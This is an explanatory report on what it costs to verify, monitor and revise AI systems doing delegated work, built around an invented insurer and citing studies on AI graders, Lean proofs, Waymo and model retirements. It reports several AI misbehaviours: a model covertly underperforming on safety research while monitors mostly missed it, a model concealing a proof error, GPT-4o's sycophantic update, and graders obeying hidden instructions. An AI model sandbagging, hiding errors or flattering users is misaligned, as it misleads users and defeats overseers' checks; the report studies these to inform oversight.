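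Experts can also write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones raised a grader's accuracy by about 27%. Breaking criteria into simple questions also helps. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an AI grader for health advice that used a tree of yes-or-no questions agreed much better with six experts than one that applied general principles (reliability of 0.88 versus 0.29). AI grading therefore shifts expert labour from marking each output to writing the criteria, at least on tasks where someone can define good work with such questions.

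How accurate a grader has to be depends on the decision. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 judged that models' answers met 36.9% of the criteria, while two groups of experts put the figure at 51.0% and 54.3%. Yet four of GPT-5.1's top five models were also in the top five of the benchmark's own physician-calibrated grader. A deployer could use a grader like GPT-5.1 to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

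Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first words of each case. On all four diagnostic cases, it earned at least 80% of the available marks from 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words). These cases had not been published online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The researchers suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses as well as clinical reasoning. If so, a grader that matched the physicians perfectly would also reward those guesses.

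Nagl also notes that AI graders tend to favour long answers, can change their verdicts between runs, and may follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. No study in the review tested whether they give proper credit to a defensible answer that differs from the expected one. Nagl thinks the evidence supports using AI graders for benchmarks and student feedback, but only to assist the examiner when a grade counts.

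### Monitoring in use

After deployment, the insurer has to measure performance on live claims that nobody has decided independently. OpenAI does something similar for health questions in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), automated monitors check responses for possible factual errors, and the share of responses flagged at least once fell by 71% in two months. More than 260 physicians support the wider effort and have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. OpenAI gives no costs, and few deployers could assemble such a panel.

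The number of flags may not fall in proportion to the number of errors, because monitors make mistakes too. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 2% of 100,000 claims wrongly, and a monitor catches 80% of the wrong decisions but also flags 3% of the right ones (all invented figures). It flags 1,600 wrong decisions and 2,940 right ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Reviewing all 4,540 at $6 each costs about $27,000 a year. If the agent halves its mistakes, the number of flags falls by only 17%.

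The insurer can correct for this if it knows how accurate the monitor is:

**true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

Here that gives (4.54% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the inputs. An insurer that believed the false-alarm rate was 2% instead of 3% would estimate the error rate at 3.3%.

Estimating the catch rate is the expensive part because it requires known mistakes. With 100 of them, the insurer would know the rate to within about 8 percentage points. But if only 2% of decisions are wrong, handlers would have to re-decide about 5,000 random claims to find 100 mistakes, which would cost $150,000, more than the original measurement. The monitor pays for itself over the following months, provided its accuracy stays the same. A new version of the agent or a storm that changes the mix of claims could affect that accuracy,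 and handlers would then have to check it again. Planting artificial mistakes is much cheaper, but those may be easier for the monitor to catch than real ones.

Adding monitors also adds false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a decline in any month, and they err independently, seven monitors will produce at least one false alarm in 30% of months and twenty will do so in 64%. Someone has to investigate each alarm. The insurer can reduce false alarms by setting stricter thresholds, but it will then take longer to notice a real decline in the agent's work.

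## The cost of verifying delivered work

Even if the insurer measures its agent's error rate well, someone still has to check the burst-pipe refusal or decide to send it unchecked. Checking can take almost no effort compared with doing the work, or just as much. The effort depends mainly on what it takes to expose a mistake, how soon it shows, and who has to look for it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

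Of all difficult work, mathematics is some of the easiest to check. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) notes that experts can take months or years to check a new proof by reading it. Lean, a language for writing mathematics, lets a computer check the proof instead. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

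In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991. The conjecture is that waves, which can focus very sharply at some moments, should focus much less at a typical one. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and took a day to check it by finishing a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

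At the same time, OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists was withholding it until they were convinced it was correct. Checking it therefore required some of the world's scarcest experts for an unknown time, whereas a computer could check OpenAI's other result in a day.

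Even with Lean, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. If a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, every theorem about such objects is true but worthless, and Lean will accept it. Reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof, but the reader has to know both the field and how it is expressed in Lean. Meta describes checking these statements as work that mathematicians still do.

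The written proof may also need its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an OpenAI model a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the successful check was not evidence that the written argument was correct.

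Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean results need five. The Lean version is therefore weaker at that point and uses a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

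They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, where the text can be arbitrarily ambiguous, so it doesn't mean that a mathematician would struggle to compare one lemma with its translation.

The mismatch matters to readers who want to learn the method and reuse it, because they have to check the paper. Those who only need to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version once an expert has read the statement. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asks outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

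The insurer has the same problem when a correct refusal comes with a faulty explanation. Software can confirm that a leak older than 14 days falls outside the policy, but it can't confirm the leak's age, because that depends on a photograph and a plumber's opinion. A formal check therefore covers only the part of the decision made after someone has established the facts.

### Two cost curves and four zones

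Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a general account of why some work is so much harder to check. Their model gives each task two costs:

**cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience**

Knowledge includes public knowledge and a company's private data. The feedback delay is the time until the outcome is known. It is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler detects and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the effective delay, because an expert can often predict how a decision will turn out.

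The cost of automating work falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and both can grow quickly. The cost of verifying it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. Catalini and colleagues conclude that AI systems will be able to do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

The model multiplies the verifier's wage by the delay before the truth is known, because the verifier is responsible for the outcome during that time, even if reading the file takes ten minutes. By this formula, verifying a claim refusal whose faults emerge on appeal after six months costs 26 times as much as verifying one whose faults emerge after one week. That ratio seems too high for a claims desk, where the handler reads both files in about the same time and the insurer carries the risk. The formula is probably better for ranking tasks than for setting a budget.

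Hiring more experienced verifiers doesn't always make verification cheaper, because their wages are higher. If wages rise with the 1.5th power of experience (an invented figure), a verifier with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41% more even if it takes half as long. The insurer might still pay more for that verifier's judgement on the hardest claims.

Delegation can also leave people with less experience. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. If the agent takes over 80% of the handlers' routine claims and no deliberate practice replaces them, the handlers' experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level. At a constant wage, verification then costs five times as much. An insurer could avoid this by paying handlers to decide some claims themselves, but it should then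 count their time as a cost of delegation.

Two thresholds divide all work into four zones. A firm automates a task if automation costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the task if verification costs less than its *verification budget*, the most it is willing to pay for the check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example at the claims desk |
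|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Calculating a payment from an agreed loss |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Judging liability for an injury whose effects may take years to appear |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Drying out a flooded kitchen, which a moisture meter can confirm |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Rebuilding trust with a town after a mishandled flood |

More computing power moves tasks into the first two zones, because it lowers the cost of automating them but not the cost of verifying the results. A task can therefore move directly from Pure Tacit to Runaway Risk. A firm may still deploy the system in that zone, especially if much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

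A deployer can move a task out of Runaway Risk by shortening the feedback delay. For example, if the agent records the policy wording and the invoice sentence it relied on, a handler can spot a misreading immediately instead of learning about it from an appeal. Liability laws instead raise the verification budget, so firms check work they would otherwise have left unchecked, but each check costs as much as before.

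The zones also show when a deployer can spend less on specification. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can safely automate work it can't fully specify or understand, provided it can verify the result. Their examples are protein folding and mathematical proofs. They contrast these with thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term effects. An insurer that can verify a repair estimate cheaply might therefore give the agent short instructions for producing one. For long-term injury claims, it would need to write more detailed instructions because it would learn about mistakes late.

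### How checking grows with the number of dimensions

Complexity, which partly reflects how many dimensions someone would have to measure to solve the task, appears in the first formula but not the second. In the model, therefore, verifying a claim with 115 performance dimensions costs no more than verifying one with seven, as long as the same expert checks both and the truth comes out equally late. An argument that verification costs rise with N needs an additional assumption.

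One such assumption is that the checker has to look at each dimension separately. Suppose each dimension has a fault with probability *q*, and each further minute spent on it catches the same share of the faults that remain, so that after *s* minutes a fraction e^(−αs) of them is left. The deployer wants to let through no more than ε faults per claim on average. Each of the N dimensions can then contribute only ε/N, and the total checking time is

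**(N/α) × ln(qN/ε)**

Checking time grows faster than N because there are more dimensions to check and each needs a stricter check. In an invented example, one minute of checking catches 63% of the faults on a dimension (α = 1), and each dimension is faulty in 5% of claims. The insurer will accept one missed fault per hundred claims. Checking a claim then takes about 25 minutes for seven dimensions, 60 for 14 and 138 for 28. If the insurer kept the time at 25 minutes, going from seven dimensions to 14 would raise missed faults about twelvefold, to 12 per hundred claims.

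Checking for faults that arise only when dimensions combine adds more work. Seven dimensions form 21 pairs and 14 form 91, so if a handler had to check just a tenth of the pairs, doubling the dimensions from seven to 14 would raise the number of extra checks from about two to about nine.

The argument fails when one check covers everything. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a whole proof, and its running time depends on the proof's length and the difficulty of its steps, not on how many qualities a mathematician might care about. The argument also fails when software can check most dimensions. If an insurer adds ten dimensions that a program can test, its claims handlers have no extra work.

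Faults that occur together also weaken the argument. An agent that used last year's policy wording may get the amount, the reason and the deductible wrong at once, so a handler who notices any of them will probably find the others. Rejecting bad work also takes less time than accepting good work, because a handler can stop at the first serious fault but must check the whole list before approving a claim. As the agent improves, more of its work will need the full check.

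### When the person checking chooses how hard to look

Both formulas assume that the verifier does the checking the deployer wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, by Huang and colleagues, instead models a worker who follows their own interests in choosing what share of tasks to delegate to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking each result. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand. The institution sees the outcome but doesn't control either choice.

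Their illustrative parameters again give the worker a 75% chance of success and the AI system 65%. The institution gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the worker gains only 8 and loses 6. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 4 units of effort, the AI system's work is free, and checking with effort *s* costs *s* units. The worker catches a share of the AI system's errors equal to

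**1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)**

where α is now the worker's checking ability.

A worker who does the task by hand expects 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 4 = 0.5 units. Delegating without checking gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so the worker gains 2.6. The institution's expected payoff falls from 6.3 to 4.9, a loss of 1.4. The worker saves 4 units of effort and bears little of the loss from the extra failures.

The worker's remaining choice is whether to check the AI system's work. Catching an error lets them redo the task, which is worth 14 × 0.75 − 4 = 6.5 units to them. Since the system makes an error 35% of the time, catching every error would be worth about 2.3 units per task on average. For a worker with ability 0.2, the first bit of checking returns only 0.91 units per unit of effort, so they don't check. Checking becomes worthwhile above an ability of about 0.22.

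| Checking ability | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Worker's gain over manual work | Institution's gain over manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14% | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.38 | 0.41 | 24% | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 53% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67% | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Huang and colleagues plot abilities only up to 1, so the last row extends their example. The worker in that row delegates everything, checks with effort of about 0.5 and raises the overall success rate to 83%, higher than the worker or the AI system achieves alone. Workers with abilities between 0.22 and 0.38 also check the output, but they catch too few errors to make up for the AI system's lower accuracy. An institution that saw them checking might wrongly conclude that delegation was working.

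Checking effort rises steeply but continuously above 0.22, while the worker switches abruptly between manual and delegated work. For a given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the worker delegates every task if delegating one is worthwhile and none otherwise.

A worker with ability 0.1 would never check the AI's work. By delegating, this worker loses 1.4 units per task, because accuracy falls by ten percentage points and a correct result is worth 14 units more than an incorrect one. The worker therefore does everything by hand if manual work costs 1.39 units, and delegates everything if it costs 1.41. That 0.02-unit increase lowers the institution's payoff by about 2.2 units per task.

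Training people to check can cause the same switch from manual work to delegation. If manual work costs 1.2 units, a worker with ability 0.2 does it all by hand. After training raises their ability to 0.3, they delegate everything and check it, but catch only 28% of the errors. This leaves the institution about 0.5 units per task worse off. A better AI system can have a similar effect on weak checkers, because they may delegate work that they still do better themselves.

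If the institution can observe checking, it could pay workers to do it. In the example with an execution cost of 4, however, no payment makes delegation to the worker with ability 0.2 worthwhile for the institution. Even at full effort, this worker catches only 29% of the errors, and the smallest bonus that would induce full effort leaves the institution 0.2 units worse off than with manual work. The institution would do better to keep this worker on manual work and give the checking to someone else.

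Real workers are less extreme than the model's because they face a mix of easy and hard tasks. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more than proportionally with the share delegated, the switch becomes gradual, but the regions where the institution gains or loses keep much the same shape. The model also leaves out false alarms. Its workers never reject a correct answer, whereas a real handler may replace a correct refusal with a mistake.

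To show how an institution could estimate the parameters, Huang and colleagues used data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician took about 173 units of time per case working alone and 117 with AI assistance. Using the model, they attribute about 107 of the 117 to checking and estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI system's errors. The data cover 38 cases, of which the AI system alone got 14 entirely right and the clinician with AI got 15, so the 9% depends on a single case. They present this as an illustration rather than a test of the model, and a hospital would need many more cases before deciding who should check what.

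### Failures too rare for a sample

Verifying a whole system, rather than one output, means showing that serious failures are rare enough to accept. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A deployer that sees no failures in *n* cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

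For the hypothetical insurer, finding no failures in 300 re-decided claims would rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 claims with no failures, which would cost $900,000 to re-decide at $30 each. These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure, so that the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n after n claims. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the limit rises to 3.75/n and the insurer needs 37,500 claims. Even if reviewers notice every failure, finding a single one raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

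Most of the cost here comes from how rare the failure is, and the number of dimensions matters less. To be 95% confident about seven kinds of failure at once, the insurer has to use an upper bound of about 4.9/n instead of 3/n for each failure rate. That raises the number of claims it must review from 30,000 to 49,000, provided the reviewers look for all seven kinds in every file.

There is far more data on driving than on most delegated work. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives the rates as 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for people. Over the distance covered, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. With so many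 crashes, chance alone could move the 82% only to between about 79% and 85%.

There is less evidence about more severe failures. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With only three events, the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 85%. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would only show that the rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall US road death rate.

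More miles wouldn't remove doubts about the comparison. People don't report every minor crash, so Waymo adjusts the human figures for injury crashes by 32%. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be nearer three-quarters. In a separate comparison, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. They had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute found that Waymo's rate for all crashes a person would report was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

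These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they drive. But in November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year and said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

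The incidents could not have affected the 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes that injure someone. It does not measure whether the cars obey road closures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can give too little weight to unusual situations and minor incidents.

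A deployer can test rare situations many times by staging them, as the insurer would with files designed to prompt a privacy breach. If a driverless car handled 300 staged freeway closures correctly, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 1% per closure. Encountering 300 real closures might take millions of miles of driving. The result applies only to closures like the staged ones, so whoever designs the test has to anticipate what real closures involve, including the police cars as well as the cones.

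### Using AI to check AI

If expert time is the bottleneck, a deployer could have a second AI system do the checking. Catalini and colleagues model this option by letting the firm pay for human or machine verification, whichever costs less, with the machine cost falling as computing power grows. Many tasks in the Runaway Risk zone would then appear affordable to verify.

They call this an illusion because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. The firm would see more of its work pass verification while undetected errors accumulated. They assume the size of this penalty in their model, so they can show what happens if errors overlap heavily but not how often that happens.

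Checking work with AI could save a lot of time and money. An AI grader can already judge one criterion in a report for about a tenth of a cent. In the Navier-Stokes case, Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare one lemma with its Lean version, and it found the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They had told it which lemma worried them, so this doesn't include the time needed to find a suspicious lemma in a long paper. The checker was useful even though it came from the same company as the proof.

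Other evidence supports the concern. The OpenAI model that corrected a faulty proof about a polynomial concealed the mistake that a checker should report, though it had been told to translate the proof rather than assess it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents named overly lenient tests as the main fault less than half as often as human engineers did. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

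A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 2,000 of its 100,000 claims wrongly, and each AI checker catches 80% of the wrong decisions (invented figures).

| Checkers | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| One | 400 |
| Two, with unrelated blind spots | 80 |
| Two, where the second catches 20% of what the first missed | 320 |
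| Two, with identical blind spots | 400 |

Each checker catches 80% of mistakes in every version, so the insurer couldn't work out which row it was in by testing them separately. Using models from different companies, or giving the second checker different information, might reduce the overlap. To estimate the overlap directly, the insurer would need mistakes that the first checker had missed. Only about one claim in 250 has such a mistake, so handlers would have to re-decide about 25,000 claims to find 100.

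The insurer can also verify an AI checker's objections with less work than its approvals. When GPT-6 Astra Ultra reported the extra derivative, it gave the equation in the paper and the lines of code, so a mathematician could confirm the fault by looking at both, without having to search for it. An approval comes with nothing similar to look at, unless the work is in a form such as Lean.

To test the approvals, handlers can re-decide a random sample of the claims that both checkers passed. If the checkers miss exactly the same errors, about 0.4% of those claims are wrong. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in a sample of 750 claims would rule out a rate that high, and checking the sample would cost $22,500. But even if the errors each checker misses are unrelated, a sample of 750 has only about a 55% chance of containing no errors, so the insurer may have to pay for a larger one.

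## The cost of revising and redeploying a system

Suppose the handlers who re-decide a sample of claims at the invented insurer find that the agent has sent its standard refusal letter to several bereaved families. The insurer had never measured tone, so its figures didn't show the problem. It now has to change the agent and redeploy it without making it worse at anything it already did well.

### From a fault to a new release

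The insurer first has to find out how many letters were bad, since three would need a different response from 300. Meanwhile, it can send a handler every claim that mentions a death, much as Waymo kept its cars on city streets while it paused freeway rides. It then changes the objective, perhaps by adding the instruction "Telephone before refusing a claim that mentions a death."

Testing that sentence takes longer than writing it. The agent may now telephone a customer whose grandmother died ten years ago, hold up payments until somebody answers, or discuss a policy with whoever picks up the phone. The insurer has to retest speed and privacy along with tone, and it can't safely assume that payments and fraud detection work as before. If any of these has got worse, it rewrites the instruction and runs the tests again. When a version passes, the insurer tries it on a small share of claims before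 using it on the rest, and keeps the old version in case it has to go back. It should also start measuring tone, so every later revision will have one more test to pass.

The reason for retesting so widely is the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They observed that machine-learning models mix their inputs, so altering or removing one input can change how much the model relies on all the others. They were writing about prediction models, such as those that decide whether to show an advert. A language model reads all its instructions together, so nobody can tell from a new sentence alone which behaviours it will affect.

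### How testing grows with the number of dimensions

Suppose each dimension causes *f* revisions a year, and each revision requires a test of all N dimensions at a cost of *t* per test. Then

**yearly testing cost = fN revisions × N tests × t = f × t × N²**

In the net-value formula, the number of revisions, *k*, and the average cost of each, *R*, now both grow with N. In an invented example, each dimension causes one revision every two years, and each revision requires a $2,000 test of every dimension. Retesting then costs $49,000 a year with seven dimensions and $196,000 a year with 14.

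Modular design can prevent this. If one system writes the letters and a separate one calculates the payments, a change to the letters might require testing only three dimensions, however many there are in total. The cost then grows in proportion to N. Sculley and colleagues recommend isolating models where a problem divides naturally. But they warn that when a system combines several models' predictions, improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if that model's remaining errors overlap more with the others' errors.

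The insurer could also release its changes in quarterly batches. The table shows the yearly cost of testing for each approach.

| Dimensions | Every revision retests everything | Every revision retests three dimensions | Four releases a year, each retesting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $49,000 | $21,000 | $56,000 |
| 14 | $196,000 | $42,000 | $112,000 |
| 28 | $784,000 | $84,000 | $224,000 |
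| 115 | $13.2 million | $345,000 | $920,000 |

Releasing changes together leaves known faults in use for longer. It also makes a new fault harder to trace, because any of the combined changes might have caused it.

Faults that share a cause, such as an out-of-date policy wording, reduce the number of revisions because a single correction repairs them all.

Automated regression tests rerun old cases to see whether anything has got worse. The number of tests still grows with N², but each test is much cheaper. At $20 a test, testing even 115 dimensions would cost only about $132,000 a year. The insurer can reuse the 2,000 claims its panel has already decided, though that may be too few. If it tested the old and new versions on separate samples, it would need about 3,800 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 2% to 3%. It would need fewer if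 it ran both versions on the same claims.

Costs can also grow faster than N². If the insurer retests pairs of dimensions that interact, and a fixed share of all pairs do, the total grows with the cube of N. Repairs can also cause new faults. If each revision has a probability *p* of breaking each of the other dimensions, and each new fault needs its own revision, then the average number of revisions for each original fault is

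**1 / (1 − p(N − 1))**

as long as p(N − 1) is below 1. With *p* at 5% (an invented figure), that comes to 1.4 revisions for seven dimensions and 2.9 for 14. At 21 dimensions, each repair causes one new fault on average, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. In practice, a team would abandon the change long before then and restore the old version.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

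In April 2025, OpenAI had to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after an update made it flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each such update combines many small changes that were each tested separately. This one included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

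Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy in their hands-on testing.

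OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B tests couldn't make up for this, because they measured whether users approved of the answers, and flattery increases approval. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

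The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

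OpenAI could act within days because it still had the earlier version, but reverting also removed any improvements in the update, at least for a time. It then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or undesirable personality traits, even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for some releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations with each update. Most of these measures add work to every later release, but neither account includes an estimate of how much.

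### What tests of an upgrade still miss

That model is now well behind the best available, and a sycophancy test should make the same mistake less likely. Favourable averages can still hide a decline, as Xu and Wu found for newer OpenAI models in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions on specialist knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and repeated each question 50 times per model. They classed a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

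From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three sets of questions, but results got reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each set. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, their method found no reliable changes.

In the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that tolerated format differences. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a payment program that expects an exact format could fail.

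A claims desk might see fewer regressions than this, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose question sets on which the models were inconsistent. Questions that a model always or never gets right can't reveal much change. Finding such regressions also takes repeated testing. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes. They measured correct answers and obedience to instructions, so their results don't show how well developers now detect flattery. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance in 2026, which suggests that subtle changes in behaviour remain hard to catch.

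### Upkeep when nothing has gone wrong

An objective can go out of date even if the system's behavior stays the same. A court may rule that a leak inside a sealed wall counts as sudden, which would make the insurer's 14-day rule unlawful for such claims. People may also start using the system differently. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the same flattery could do more harm.

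A model that has adapted to a faulty input can also make worse predictions when somebody corrects the fault, as Sculley and colleagues describe. Suppose the insurer's weather service has always overstated rainfall by a tenth, and the insurer used those figures to set its threshold for storm damage. When the service corrects its figures, the agent starts refusing valid claims.

Sculley and colleagues describe these obligations as *technical debt*, Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for the later work created by moving quickly now. Taking on such debt can be sensible, but it needs continuing work and compounds if neglected. They argue that machine learning adds its own forms of debt to those of ordinary software, such as thresholds set by hand for an earlier version and other teams using a model's output without telling its owners. They draw on experience at Google and admit that they have no way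 to measure the debt. Catalini and colleagues extend the idea to AI alignment, which they treat as continuing maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight eventually becomes too little.

For deployers that rent a model, the provider sets part of the maintenance schedule. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public GitHub projects for changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, and popular projects were no earlier than obscure ones. Of the late replacements that two people checked by hand, 40% repaired a failure and 45% were planned changes that didn't mention one. Some failures were easy to overlook, such as an application for identifying animal breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

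The amount of work depended on how the application used the model. The median replacement added six lines of code where the application only sent prompts, 63 where it used tools or agents, and 693 where developers had fine-tuned the old model (trained it further for their own purpose). Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Developers may test without recording it, so the share of replacements tested is probably higher, but Kim concludes that most replacements go unmeasured.

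*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what carefully replacing a model involved at Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. The pass rate fell partly because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers less. When asked for a trend "over time", for example, it might not sort the results by date.

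The team rewrote the prompts for the failed tasks and reran the tests until everything passed on GPT-4.1. One prompt grew from a few short instructions to a list of rules with worked examples. A newer model can therefore need a longer specification than the old one, at least when it no longer infers what users left unstated. Passing every test is also weaker evidence that a system works after a team has rewritten its prompts to pass them. Tripathi and colleagues accept that regression tests protect only the current workload, so they built a second set of 110 questions drawn from their customers' use, which still needs manual checking.

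At Verint, which sells customer-service software, models reach the end of their life about every 12 months. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team rejected candidates that couldn't produce the required format, answered less accurately or took too long. They also searched the answers for unwanted phrases such as "according to", and had to find models available in every region the service covers.

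To limit the labour, three people graded only 146 answers, and the team used those grades to estimate how often an automated grader was wrong. It can reuse the grades for later models, so the next replacement should take less work. A forced revision can also leave a deployer with a better system. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was cheaper and faster, and its share of correct answers on the company's own questions was an estimated 10 percentage points higher, though with so few graded answers the plausible range is 4 to 16 points.

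### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

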